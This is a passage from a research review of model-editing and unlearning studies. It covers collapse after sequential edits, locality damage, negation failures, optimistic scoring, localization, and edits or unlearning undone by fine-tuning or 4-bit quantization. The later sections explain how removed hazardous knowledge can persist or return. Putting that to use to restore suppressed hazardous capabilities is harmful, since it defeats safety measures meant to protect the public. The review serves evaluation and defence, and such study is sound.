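Anand also tested whether the edited models gave worse answers in practice. For each fact, he wrote a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, and added 600 irrelevant documents to the collection. A search program gave the model the three best matches, which were always the three documents written for that fact.

The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, the figure was 45.4% with MEMIT and 47.1% with the cautious LoRA. Every model received the same documents, so the search program can't have caused the difference. The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because real searches don't usually return two bad documents for every good one.

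The size of the effect is hard to predict for another model. On Mistral-7B, the cautious LoRA edits raised the area under the risk-coverage curve by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits. The smallest rise was more than ten times the largest rise from matched noise. Anand therefore has good evidence that the effect exists on Mistral, but not of its size.

### Collapsed models that pass the standard tests

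Anand tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to about chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral (0.2425) and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and the locality scores looked normal.

He used the settings published with the editing software, with one exception. To save time, he used 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect old knowledge. This may have made the two methods somewhat more damaging.

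A ruined model can get a perfect score for edit success if the test only compares the new answer with the old one. The same Qwen model scored 0% on edit success and 0.07% on locality in Jeong and colleagues' stricter test after 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit. Its average on five general tests fell from 54.75 to 17.53.

The collapse isn't gradual, and its severity depends on the order of the edits. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, Anand's Qwen model still scored about 0.63 on MMLU. After 1,000 edits, applied in three different orders, it scored 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175. Someone who tested only the third order would have found the model damaged but still working.

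Longer edits can ruin a model after fewer edits. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited whole passages of text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time, then tested whether it could judge if a review was positive, if a sentence was grammatical and if two sentences meant the same. With two existing methods, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy on all three tasks was close to zero after 100 edits. Guessing would get about half of these two-way questions right, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. With a third method, MOSE, accuracy took 500 edits to fall that low.

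### Damage to neighbouring medical facts

CounterFact's edits are invented, and many are absurd. Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, instead used 283 real findings about which of two cancer treatments works better, all published since the start of 2025. They added the findings in 48 weekly batches to five models with 4 or 8 billion weights. To test locality, they asked the models about a different disease in the same branch of oncology and had another language model grade the answers.

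AlphaEdit lowered locality scores by 20 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model, and MEMIT lowered them by 4 to 56. MEMIT's largest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 56 points on neighbouring facts and also became worse at the facts the edits were meant to add.

Both methods also damaged abilities unrelated to medicine. Averaged over the five models, scores for knowledge and reasoning fell by 36% with MEMIT and 79% with AlphaEdit, relative to the unedited models. They fell by 4% to 5% with three kinds of LoRA fine-tuning. Some of this smaller loss may be chance variation, because the measure includes declines but treats improvements as zero.

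Fine-tuning also sometimes damaged neighbouring facts. It lowered the locality score of a medical version of Llama by 21 to 31 points, but changed the scores of the other four models by no more than about a point. The safest methods left the weights unchanged and either stored the new facts in a separate memory or searched a collection of documents for each question.

### Studies that found little damage

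Liu and colleagues' method, ManiEdit, avoided the collapse they saw in the other methods. It penalises changes most in the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, and it keeps each new edit away from the keys of earlier ones. After 500 passages, accuracy went from 93.8% to 94.2% on reviews and from 83.6% to 82.5% on grammar, and didn't change on sentence pairs.

Yang and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FisherEdit, in batches of 100. Perplexity was 10.8 after 200 edits and 11.1 after 1,000, and performance stayed stable on six tests that included programming, science and following instructions. FisherEdit uses MMLU questions to decide which weights to protect, but MMLU wasn't one of the six tests, so the stability extended beyond the questions used for calibration.

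Jeong and colleagues looked for the source of the damage in the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for making the new answer ever more likely, but does not control the relative probabilities of the other tokens. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%, and penalises changes in how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

KLOD and LocFT-BF, a recent fine-tuning method, were each used to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both had edit success above 99%. In the locality test, 1.87% of predictions stayed the same with LocFT-BF and 44.75% with KLOD, so even KLOD changed more than half of them. The average score on general tests fell from 62.11 before the edits to 41.92 with LocFT-BF and 60.77 with KLOD. However, KLOD's edits carried over to fewer paraphrases, 47% compared with 56% for LocFT-BF.

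Park and Jo studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They adapted MEMIT to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and inserted up to 2,000 facts in a single batch. After 2,000 edits, LLaDA's average on six general tests had risen from 76.3 to 76.8, and Dream's from 70.5 to 72.0. These averages can't show whether diffusion models are unusually robust, because there are no results for ordinary models edited in the same way.

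### Why the results disagree

| Study | Method and model | Edits | General ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand | AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 in batches | MMLU fell from 0.63 to 0.28 |
| Thede and colleagues | AlphaEdit on five models | 283 in 48 batches | 79% loss in knowledge and reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | AnyEdit on Qwen2.5-7B | 100 passages, one at a time | near zero on three tasks |
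| Liu and colleagues | ManiEdit on Qwen2.5-7B | 500 passages, one at a time | within about 1 point on three tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | FisherEdit on Llama-3-8B | 1,000 in batches of 100 | stable on six tests |
| Jeong and colleagues | KLOD on Llama-3-8B | 3,000 trained together | average fell from 62.1 to 60.8 |
| Park and Jo | MEMIT on LLaDA | 2,000 in one batch | average rose from 76.3 to 76.8 |

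The number of edits matters, but it can't explain the table by itself, since 283 medical updates did more harm than 2,000 facts inserted at once. MEMIT balances all the facts in a batch against the old knowledge in one calculation, whereas the side effects of successive batches can accumulate. Anand's results with AlphaEdit fit this explanation. After the same 1,000 edits, the Qwen model scored 0.5750 on MMLU with batches of 200 and 0.2275 with batches of 50. Thede and colleagues saw no such difference between weekly and daily updates, but updating daily only raised the number of batches from 48 to 98.

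KLOD's 3,000 edits count as simultaneous, although Jeong and colleagues call them sequential. They trained on all the edits together, in shuffled groups and over several passes. Someone who corrects a model every week would have to keep the old edits and repeat the training to do the same.

An editing method's settings can determine whether a model still works after editing. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of each change. At the weakest setting, the changes grew by many orders of magnitude as the edits continued, but they stayed bounded when the penalty was 100 times stronger. But tuning doesn't always prevent damage. Thede and colleagues tuned each method on older medical findings and rejected settings with poor locality where they could, yet MEMIT and AlphaEdit still caused severe damage.

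Even closely matched experiments can disagree. Yang and colleagues report 64% edit success for MEMIT after 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in batches of 100. Anand reports 100% with the same model, benchmark, number of edits and batch size. The difference probably comes from details such as the prompt format or software settings, which an editor might not think to check.

The damage also depends on the model. MEMIT lowered Qwen-3-4B's score on neighbouring medical facts by only 4 points, while the same updates lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 56. In Anand's experiments, MEMIT left Qwen usable but ruined Mistral. He found no principle that would predict which combinations of method and model remain usable.

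The same method can look safe or destructive depending on the test. Thede and colleagues also ran MEMIT on a benchmark of changing facts from Wikidata, using the same Qwen and Llama models, and the average loss on neighbouring facts was only 1.9 points. LocFT-BF scored 1.87% on locality after CounterFact edits but 51.24% after the same number of edits from ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark. CounterFact's new answers are very unlikely under the unedited model, so producing them probably takes a larger change to the weights. Before any editing, Llama predicted under 1% of those answers' tokens correctly, compared with 26% for ZsRE.

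The encouraging results for FisherEdit, KLOD and ManiEdit come from the people who developed them. AlphaEdit also did well in its developers' tests, but collapsed when other people tested it. The newer methods may hold up better, but their tests check answers, so they wouldn't reveal the harm Anand found in how a model uses documents.

### What a single edit does

Anand's experiments suggest that one edit rarely harms a model's general abilities, since even 100 MEMIT edits did little damage. Those edits left Qwen's MMLU score within half a point of its original value and raised its perplexity by less than 1%. By contrast, 100 cautious edits made by LoRA fine-tuning more than doubled perplexity, from 9.80 to 22.07.

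*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit can make a model collapse. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced such failures to an inconsistency in the software. ROME's formula divides by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, which is always positive when both copies of the key k\* are the same. The software used the key averaged over several random openings for one copy and the key from the bare prompt for the other. If the two keys differ enough, the divisor can be close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous. This happened mainly when the subject was the first token of the prompt, because keys in that position differ greatly from keys elsewhere. Using the same kind of key throughout prevents the collapse.

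A single edit can also disturb other facts about the same subject. Park and Jo made 100 separate edits about well-known people and things to two ordinary models and two diffusion models. They then asked about other properties of each subject, which should have stayed the same, and the models answered 41% to 73% of the questions correctly. Some of the wrong answers may predate the edits, and the scores cover only successful edits, of which there were just 18 in one case. After changing one fact about a subject, it is still worth checking the others.

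### When unlearning removes too much

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge close to the subject it targets. Li and colleagues found this in their own tests of RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The edited model kept most of its knowledge of college-level biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Its overall MMLU score fell by only about one point.

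An average can easily hide such a loss. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If all subjects count equally and a model drops from 55% to the guessing level of 25% in virology, its average falls by 30/57, or about half a percentage point, but a medical student using the model to revise virology would notice at once.

The loss results from how the methods work. RMU can affect a student's harmless question if its activations resemble those for hazardous text and the retain set contains too little text like the question. Gradient ascent tends to do the most damage to the model's performance on text that resembles what the editor wants to remove.

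A useful test would therefore focus on topics closely related to the removed subject. MedKIT's locality questions do this for fact editing, staying within one branch of oncology but changing the disease. For an unlearned model, the equivalent would be questions from introductory virology courses, scored separately by topic.

Adding virology textbooks to the retain collection should reduce the loss, but it may also preserve some of the hazardous knowledge. How a virus binds to human cells matters both to someone designing a vaccine and to someone trying to make the virus spread more easily. An editor can't remove that fact for only one of them, so the editor has to decide beforehand which harmless uses to give up.

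## Tests of whether an edit reaches every form of the flaw

An edited model can give the new answer to the original prompt and several rewordings of it, but fail when asked about the fact in a different way. The usual paraphrase test rarely catches this because its prompts all ask for the same answer in much the same way. Researchers have since written harder tests that put "not" in the question, ask for "true" or "false", make the fact one step in a larger problem, or let the model write its answer without help. Edits do much worse on these tests, though the failures with "not" may have little to do with editing.

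### Asking the question with "not"

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Like ROME, these methods use a formula to rewrite a chosen place in the network. The researchers edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with facts from four collections, making 2,000 edits from each collection in batches of 100.

One of the edits changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". If the prompt ends in "is not" instead, any language except English would be correct. Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, editing the model with the statement that her mother tongue is not English and then asking what it is. In each case they counted how often the model produced every token of "English", or of the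 corresponding answer for other facts.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the nine methods on Llama. An ideal edit would score 100% in the first column of figures and close to zero in the other two.

| Source of the facts | Edited with "is", asked with "is" | Edited with "is", asked with "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked with "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
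| ZsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

The last column shows that editing in "X is not Y" usually taught the model to answer "Y". Trying to remove a false claim by teaching the model that it is false can therefore make the model repeat the claim.

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four collections, but their figures for Wiki-Counterfact contradict this. When the questions used "is not", Llama repeated the new answer in at most 8% of cases and Qwen in at most 15%. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since one wrong token in a long answer counts as a miss. Llama scored 76% to 81% on the same questions under the looser, probability-based measure that most editing papers use.

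### Asking whether the new fact is true

In a second test, Liu and colleagues showed the model a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and told it to reply "True" or "False". The correct reply after the edit was always "True". They left out statements that had not produced a true-or-false reply before the edit, and those the model called true both before and after it.

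After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer to 98% of direct questions but called only 65% of the statements true. For Qwen, the figures were 93% and 37%. On MQuAKE, the share of statements called true was lower, at 16% to 34% for Llama and, with all but one editing method, 12% to 17% for Qwen. The exception was EMMET, after which Qwen called 74% of the statements true, although it gave the new answer to only 38% of the direct questions. It may simply have become more inclined to say "True".

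These failures could come from general damage to the model rather than from shallow edits. Every model in the experiment had received 2,000 edits, and Anand found that 1,000 can be enough to ruin a model's general abilities. A damaged model could repeat "English" after the right prompt and still be unable to judge a statement. Running the same test after a single edit would distinguish between the two explanations.

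### Why a small edit might take a shortcut

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack. An attacker can add faint noise to a photograph of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon. The noise has nothing to do with gibbons, but it works because a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output will use any route through the network, including meaningless ones. An edit is also a search for a small change that produces a chosen output, so it may link "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

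Part of this argument follows from how the methods work. They take the key k\* at the last token of the subject's name. These language models process text from left to right, so the numbers at "Darrieux" depend only on the text up to that point. The prompts ending in "is" and "is not" therefore produce the same key, and the edited layer returns the same value for both. Only the processing of later tokens can distinguish them. The search for the new value v\* doesn't test any prompt with "not" in it, so it doesn't favor a value that later processing would handle correctly in such prompts.

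However, the same reasoning applies to facts the model learned in training. If Meng and colleagues are right about how these layers store facts, an unedited model also retrieves "French" when it processes the name, before it reaches the word "not". The shortcut argument holds only if models handle negation worse for edited facts than for ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues give no negation scores for the unedited models, so their experiment can't show this.

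### How unedited models handle "not"

Unedited models also handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly newer version of the model that Liu and colleagues edited, did worst at 71%. This is within the 67% to 77% range for edited Llama on CounterFact. The prompts and scoring differ, so the match is only rough, but it makes the negation results for edited models much less surprising.

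*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when models chose between two answers. Given a prompt such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model should rate "mammal" above "frog". Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 50.5% of negated prompts, about the rate expected from guessing, and in 95.2% of the versions without "not". The figures for Qwen2.5 were 57.6% and 93.5%.

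Adding "not" does affect the models' output. In 97% of Llama's prompt pairs, it shifted the answers' scores in the right direction, though often too little to change which answer ranked first. This was partly because attention in the later layers promoted words that often occur together, such as "amphibian" and "frog". When Zhou and colleagues switched off much of that attention, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%.

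Yoon and colleagues also found that the higher a model's initial confidence in an answer, the more often it repeats that answer. Editing methods push the new answer's probability very high, so an edited fact may behave like one in which the model has unusually high confidence. If the model barely distinguishes "is" from "is not", that would also explain the last column of the table, because training it to say "English" after one phrase would make it say "English" after the other.

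A fair test would pair each edited fact with one that the same model had learned in training and held with equal confidence. Researchers could then compare how much "not" lowers the probability of each answer. Until someone does this, the negation results are only weak evidence that editing causes the wrong answers, though they are good evidence that edited models answer negated questions wrongly. Editing doesn't seem to fix this problem either. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), using AlphaEdit to add negated facts helped only slightly with negated text.

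### What should follow from the new fact

Changing a fact should also change whatever depends on it. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this with medical exam questions that a model had answered wrongly. They edited the model to correct one answer at a time, then asked it about a new clinical situation that required the same knowledge. The model had also failed these follow-up questions before the edit.

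| Method, on Llama-3.1-8B | Edited question | New clinical situation |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 46.6% | 41.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% |

These figures come from the larger of two question sets, and even those in the first column are far below the 90% or more that editing papers usually report. The true effect may be even smaller. The exam behind this set offers four options per question, and if the test did too, a model that dropped its old wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time. Luck may also explain an odd result on the smaller set, where MEMIT did better on the new situations (50.0%) than on the edited questions (39.1%).

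Chen and colleagues raised scores by up to 11.3% by editing in an explanation that the model itself had written from a reference text, rather than the bare answer. This suggests that part of the problem is how little information a one-word target contains.

For general knowledge, Chen and colleagues cite RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that tests whether editing one fact also updates related facts. Most methods often failed to update the related facts. Liu and colleagues cite similar failures on questions that take several steps to answer.

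The way ROME computes an edit suggests a reason. Suppose an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris and a user asks which river flows through the city where it stands. The model has to get from the Space Needle to Paris and then to the Seine, although the question never mentions Paris. ROME chooses v\* to make the model output "Paris" at the end of a short prompt. It doesn't test whether v\* also works as the starting point for a second lookup, and any earlier layers that could have helped with that lookup have already run.

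A question in the other direction, such as a request for a list of towers in Paris, doesn't mention the Space Needle, so the model never produces the edited key. The share s of the edit that reaches such a question will probably be small, and the list will probably stay the same. An editor who wants both directions to change has to edit both.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Even on direct questions, edits fail more often than the usual scores suggest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, assembled 19,249 questions from three public question-answering sets and used six editing methods to correct the ones that a model got wrong. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model. The edited copies of Llama-2-7b-chat answered 38.5% of the questions correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the scoring that editing papers normally use.

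The usual scoring helps the model in two ways that no user could. With teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct beginning of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the test checks whether the model would produce "Röntgen" after "Wilhelm Conrad", even if the model would have begun with another name. With truncation, the test ignores everything the model writes beyond the length of the correct answer.

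To see how much each kind of help mattered, Yang and colleagues removed them one after another on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 of the questions. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
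| Another language model grades the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME and MEMIT lost most in the last step. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. For example, one was supposed to name Mary Kom as a member of India's upper house of parliament. It began with her name, then described her as a boxer who had qualified for the Olympics.

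WISE and GRACE store their edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged. Thede and colleagues found that methods of this kind did the least damage to other medical facts. GRACE also left unrelated answers untouched in Yang and colleagues' tests, but a few lines of instructions before the question made most of its edits fail. A stored correction that applies only to inputs nearly identical to the edited one has few side effects because it rarely takes effect.

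Rewording the question affected accuracy much less than the choice of scoring did. Average accuracy across all methods and models fell from 38.9% on the original wording to 35.1% on a reworded version. A method could therefore do well on paraphrases under the usual scoring and still fail most users.

This test counts both a repeat of the false claim and a correct answer followed by rambling as failures, so a low score doesn't mean that the old answer survived. For someone who wants the model to stop repeating the claim, the rambling answer is the better result.

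Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row. The model edited by fine-tuning then answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, while the average for the other five methods was about 3%. Later edits were overwriting earlier ones, in addition to damaging the rest of the model. When the researchers added 100 facts with MEMIT in five batches, accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as they added the later batches.

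### Whether it helps to find the fact first

If edits miss some forms of a fact because they change the wrong part of the network, finding the right part should help. ROME edits a layer chosen by causal tracing, which restores one internal state at a time after noise has disrupted the model's answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. ROME and MEMIT usually edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, and edits there worked even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had placed there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

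The layer ROME edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Both figures are less informative than they look, because average success was above 96% at every layer but the last. This left tracing little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from failures at the last layer.

Hase and colleagues found similar results when they used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and when they erased a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This would explain why an edit can succeed far from the original fact, and would mean that a successful edit doesn't show that the original fact is gone.

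### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing finds the wrong stage of recalling a fact. When a model completes a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, early feed-forward layers add the sport to the numbers the model computes at the athlete's name. Later parts carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into a word. Causal tracing and similar methods look for parts with a strong effect on the output, so they tend to pick the later stage. An edit there can block one way of expressing the fact and leave others working, much as a patch to one screen of a program leaves the other screens showing the same faulty data.

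To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, depending on the model. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward blocks in that range. For comparison, they fine-tuned an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing, all the feed-forward blocks, or the whole model.

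In one experiment, models were trained to forget which athletes play basketball while still remembering which sports other athletes play. The models were then asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, which the training hadn't used.

| Weights that training could change | Still answered correctly, original prompt | Still answered correctly, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
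| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Three of these edits looked equally complete when tested with the original prompt, but their results differed on the multiple-choice version, where causal tracing did much worse than no localization. Editing the lookup layers beat training the whole model by less than 9 percentage points.

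The advantage of editing the lookup layers depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 individual athletes a new sport, edits to these layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than any other edits, by more than 40 points. When they changed every player of one sport to golf, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. Editing the lookup layers also worked best on CounterFact questions in multiple-choice form.

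Guo and colleagues also found that, after edits to the parts chosen by causal tracing, a classifier could still identify the athletes' original sports from the early layers almost perfectly. Retraining these models on half of the edited athletes restored as much as 63% of the original answers for the other half. The figure was about 20% after edits to the lookup layers, and fairly close to that after edits made by training the whole model.

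### Copying weights from one model to another

Tracing changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, changed its weights. They copied a single component's weights into a base model from a version trained to follow instructions, then ran the base model. If this restored part of the internal state that goes with following an instruction, the component's own weights probably held some of that ability.

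For an instruction to write only in capital letters, copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers, while copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers. When Sun and colleagues disabled a few of these heads, performance fell sharply, but adding the heads to the base model recovered little of that performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads seem to pass on a signal that the neurons create, so a behaviour can depend on a part that doesn't produce it.

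Sun and colleagues found that no single early neuron contributed much to performance, but performance collapsed suddenly once they had disabled enough of them together. An editor who tests one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that none is important. The neurons also differed between instructions. Restoring 2,000 neurons found for one instruction helped mostly with that instruction, and only partly with the other five they studied, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. Removing one form of a behaviour could therefore leave related forms mostly intact.

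The method needs two versions of the same model, one with the behaviour and one without. An editor who wants to remove something learned in the original training usually has no version without it. Testing every neuron exactly would also take about 20 days on three graphics cards for a model with 13 billion weights. A faster approximation took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method.

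### Whether the localization results conflict

Hase and colleagues measured whether causal tracing of a fact predicts the layer at which an edit to it will succeed. Guo and colleagues measured whether an edit still holds when the question takes another form. An edit can easily succeed at a given layer and still fail when the question changes form, and Guo and colleagues' results confirm that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. The two groups disagree over the broader conclusion that localization doesn't help editing, which Hase and colleagues' experiments support only for the methods they tried.

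Sun and colleagues studied instruction following rather than factual recall, and they didn't test whether a removal carries over to new prompts. Their results still fit Guo and colleagues' explanation, since both groups found early components that supply information and later ones that pass it on. These results also help explain why tracing misleads editors, because a method based on activations can pick out components that only pass information on.

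The case for locating the mechanism first therefore rests mostly on Guo and colleagues' work, which edited at most 64 individual facts and groups of athletes who share a sport. Those facts have a conveniently simple structure, each pairing one name with one of three sports, and finding the lookup layers took manual analysis of each model. Training the whole model on the same examples needed none of that analysis and did nearly as well in the basketball test. An editor could start by training the whole model, hold back some forms of the question for testing, and look for the mechanism only if those forms still produce the old answer.

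## Tests of whether a removed behaviour comes back

Most language models change after an edit. Customers fine-tune them for their own tasks, and operators round their weights to fit them on cheaper hardware. Either change can unintentionally undo the edit, much as a software update can overwrite a patched file. Researchers have also deliberately restored removed knowledge to find out whether an edit had deleted it or only hidden it.

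### Edits after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested 254 configurations. They edited four models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, a method in which a small trained network computes the edit. Each model received 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits from CounterFact or ZsRE. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or multi-step questions. Some runs changed every weight, while others used LoRA or its variant DoRA.

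An edit counts as flipped if it succeeded before the fine-tuning and failed afterwards. A CounterFact edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, while a ZsRE edit succeeds only if the model produces the new answer. The table shows success rates for 1,000 ZsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
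|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Light fine-tuning with LoRA cut AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama2 from 93.23% to 50.45%. But nearly all the edits to GPT-J lasted when fine-tuning could change every weight, and MEMIT's success rate on GPT2-XL rose slightly. Cheng and colleagues think some failed edits began to work because fine-tuning had erased other edits that conflicted with them. No kind of fine-tuning preserved edits best in every model. Larger batches of edits usually decayed more. After LoRA, 88.79% of MEMIT's edits to GPT-J worked in a batch of 100, compared with 66.52% in a batch of 10,000.

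The success rates are a better guide here than the counts of flipped edits. The paper's abstract gives AlphaEdit on GPT-J as the worst case, with 25.27% of successful edits flipped. But the success rate in that test fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, a relative loss of 44%, and the table includes larger losses. The two measures may score long answers differently. The paper prints identical results on both sets of facts for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama2, which is probably a copying error, so the table omits that combination.

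When fine-tuning removes an edited answer, the original doesn't always return. One edit changed where the model said Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning it answered "London". In another case the original answer came back. Edits whose new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer. These are only examples, so they don't show how often fine-tuning restores the original answer.

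### Why edited facts fade first

Fine-tuning also makes models lose some of what they learned in their original training, so edits might fade only as part of that general loss. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 XL by tracking 50 facts that they had edited and 100 that the model had learned in training. They made the edits one at a time, or ten at a time with MEMIT, so the damage that builds up over thousands of edits can't explain their results.

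They fine-tuned the edited models in four ways: on web text, on factual statements in the style of CounterFact, on sorting film reviews and on following instructions. None of the training data concerned the edited facts. The edited models answered about 80% of the ordinary facts correctly before fine-tuning and roughly the same share afterwards. Fine-tuning weakened the edited facts more. ROME and MEMIT edits held up worst in three of the four tasks, but ROME's held up best when the training data resembled the prompts used for editing. Edits by MALMEN, another method that trains a network to compute them, held up about as well as ordinary facts except on the factual statements. Llama3-8B gave similar results on instruction following, the only task Wen and Zhang tried on it.

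Fine-tuning may undo a ROME edit because the edit depends on a single link between the key k\* and the value v\*. Fine-tuning can break that link by changing the edited table itself. It can also change earlier layers, so that the same name produces a different key, or later layers, so that they respond differently to v\*. If many layers contribute to a fact learned in training, as Hase and colleagues suggested, that fact doesn't depend on a single such link.

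Wen and Zhang's other experiments fit this explanation. When they trained only the last eight of the model's 48 layers, the edited facts lasted as well as the ordinary ones. The edits lasted worst when they trained the five layers centred on the edited one.

Cheng and colleagues, however, report that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning erased more edits than training every layer. For Llama2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, edit success was 60.30% with the edited layers frozen and 90.55% with every layer trained. This evidence is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives only 48.60% to 56.90% after fine-tuning for the same model, method and facts. Compared with those figures, freezing would look slightly helpful. Freezing also lowered the score on the new task from 81.00% to 72.46%. It is still worth trying for a company that does its own fine-tuning, but a customer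 who doesn't know about the edit would have no reason to do it.

### How rounding can erase an edit

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible values, so the software divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the size of a step as

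step = largest weight in the block / 2^(bits − 1)

where "largest" ignores the sign. If the largest weight is 1, the step is 1/8 = 0.125 at 4 bits and 1/128, or about 0.008, at 8 bits.

Suppose an edit raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, and the nearest values available at 4 bits are 0.25 and 0.375. Both the old and the new weight are below the midpoint, 0.3125, so both round to 0.25 and the edit to this weight disappears. An edit from 0.31 to 0.32 would cross the midpoint and raise the rounded weight by 0.125, more than twelve times the intended amount.

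If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere within its step, a change of 0.01 crosses a boundary with probability 0.01/0.125, or 8%. Rounding therefore replaces small changes that worked together across all the weights with large changes in about one weight in twelve, though the average change stays the same. At 8 bits the step is smaller than 0.01, so every change of that size alters the rounded value.

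Real unlearning makes much smaller changes. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after gradient ascent combined with training on retained text. The weights had changed by about 0.00003 on average, and 83% hadn't changed at all. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits using one step size for the whole model, the step was 0.268, sixteen times the largest change to any weight. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before.

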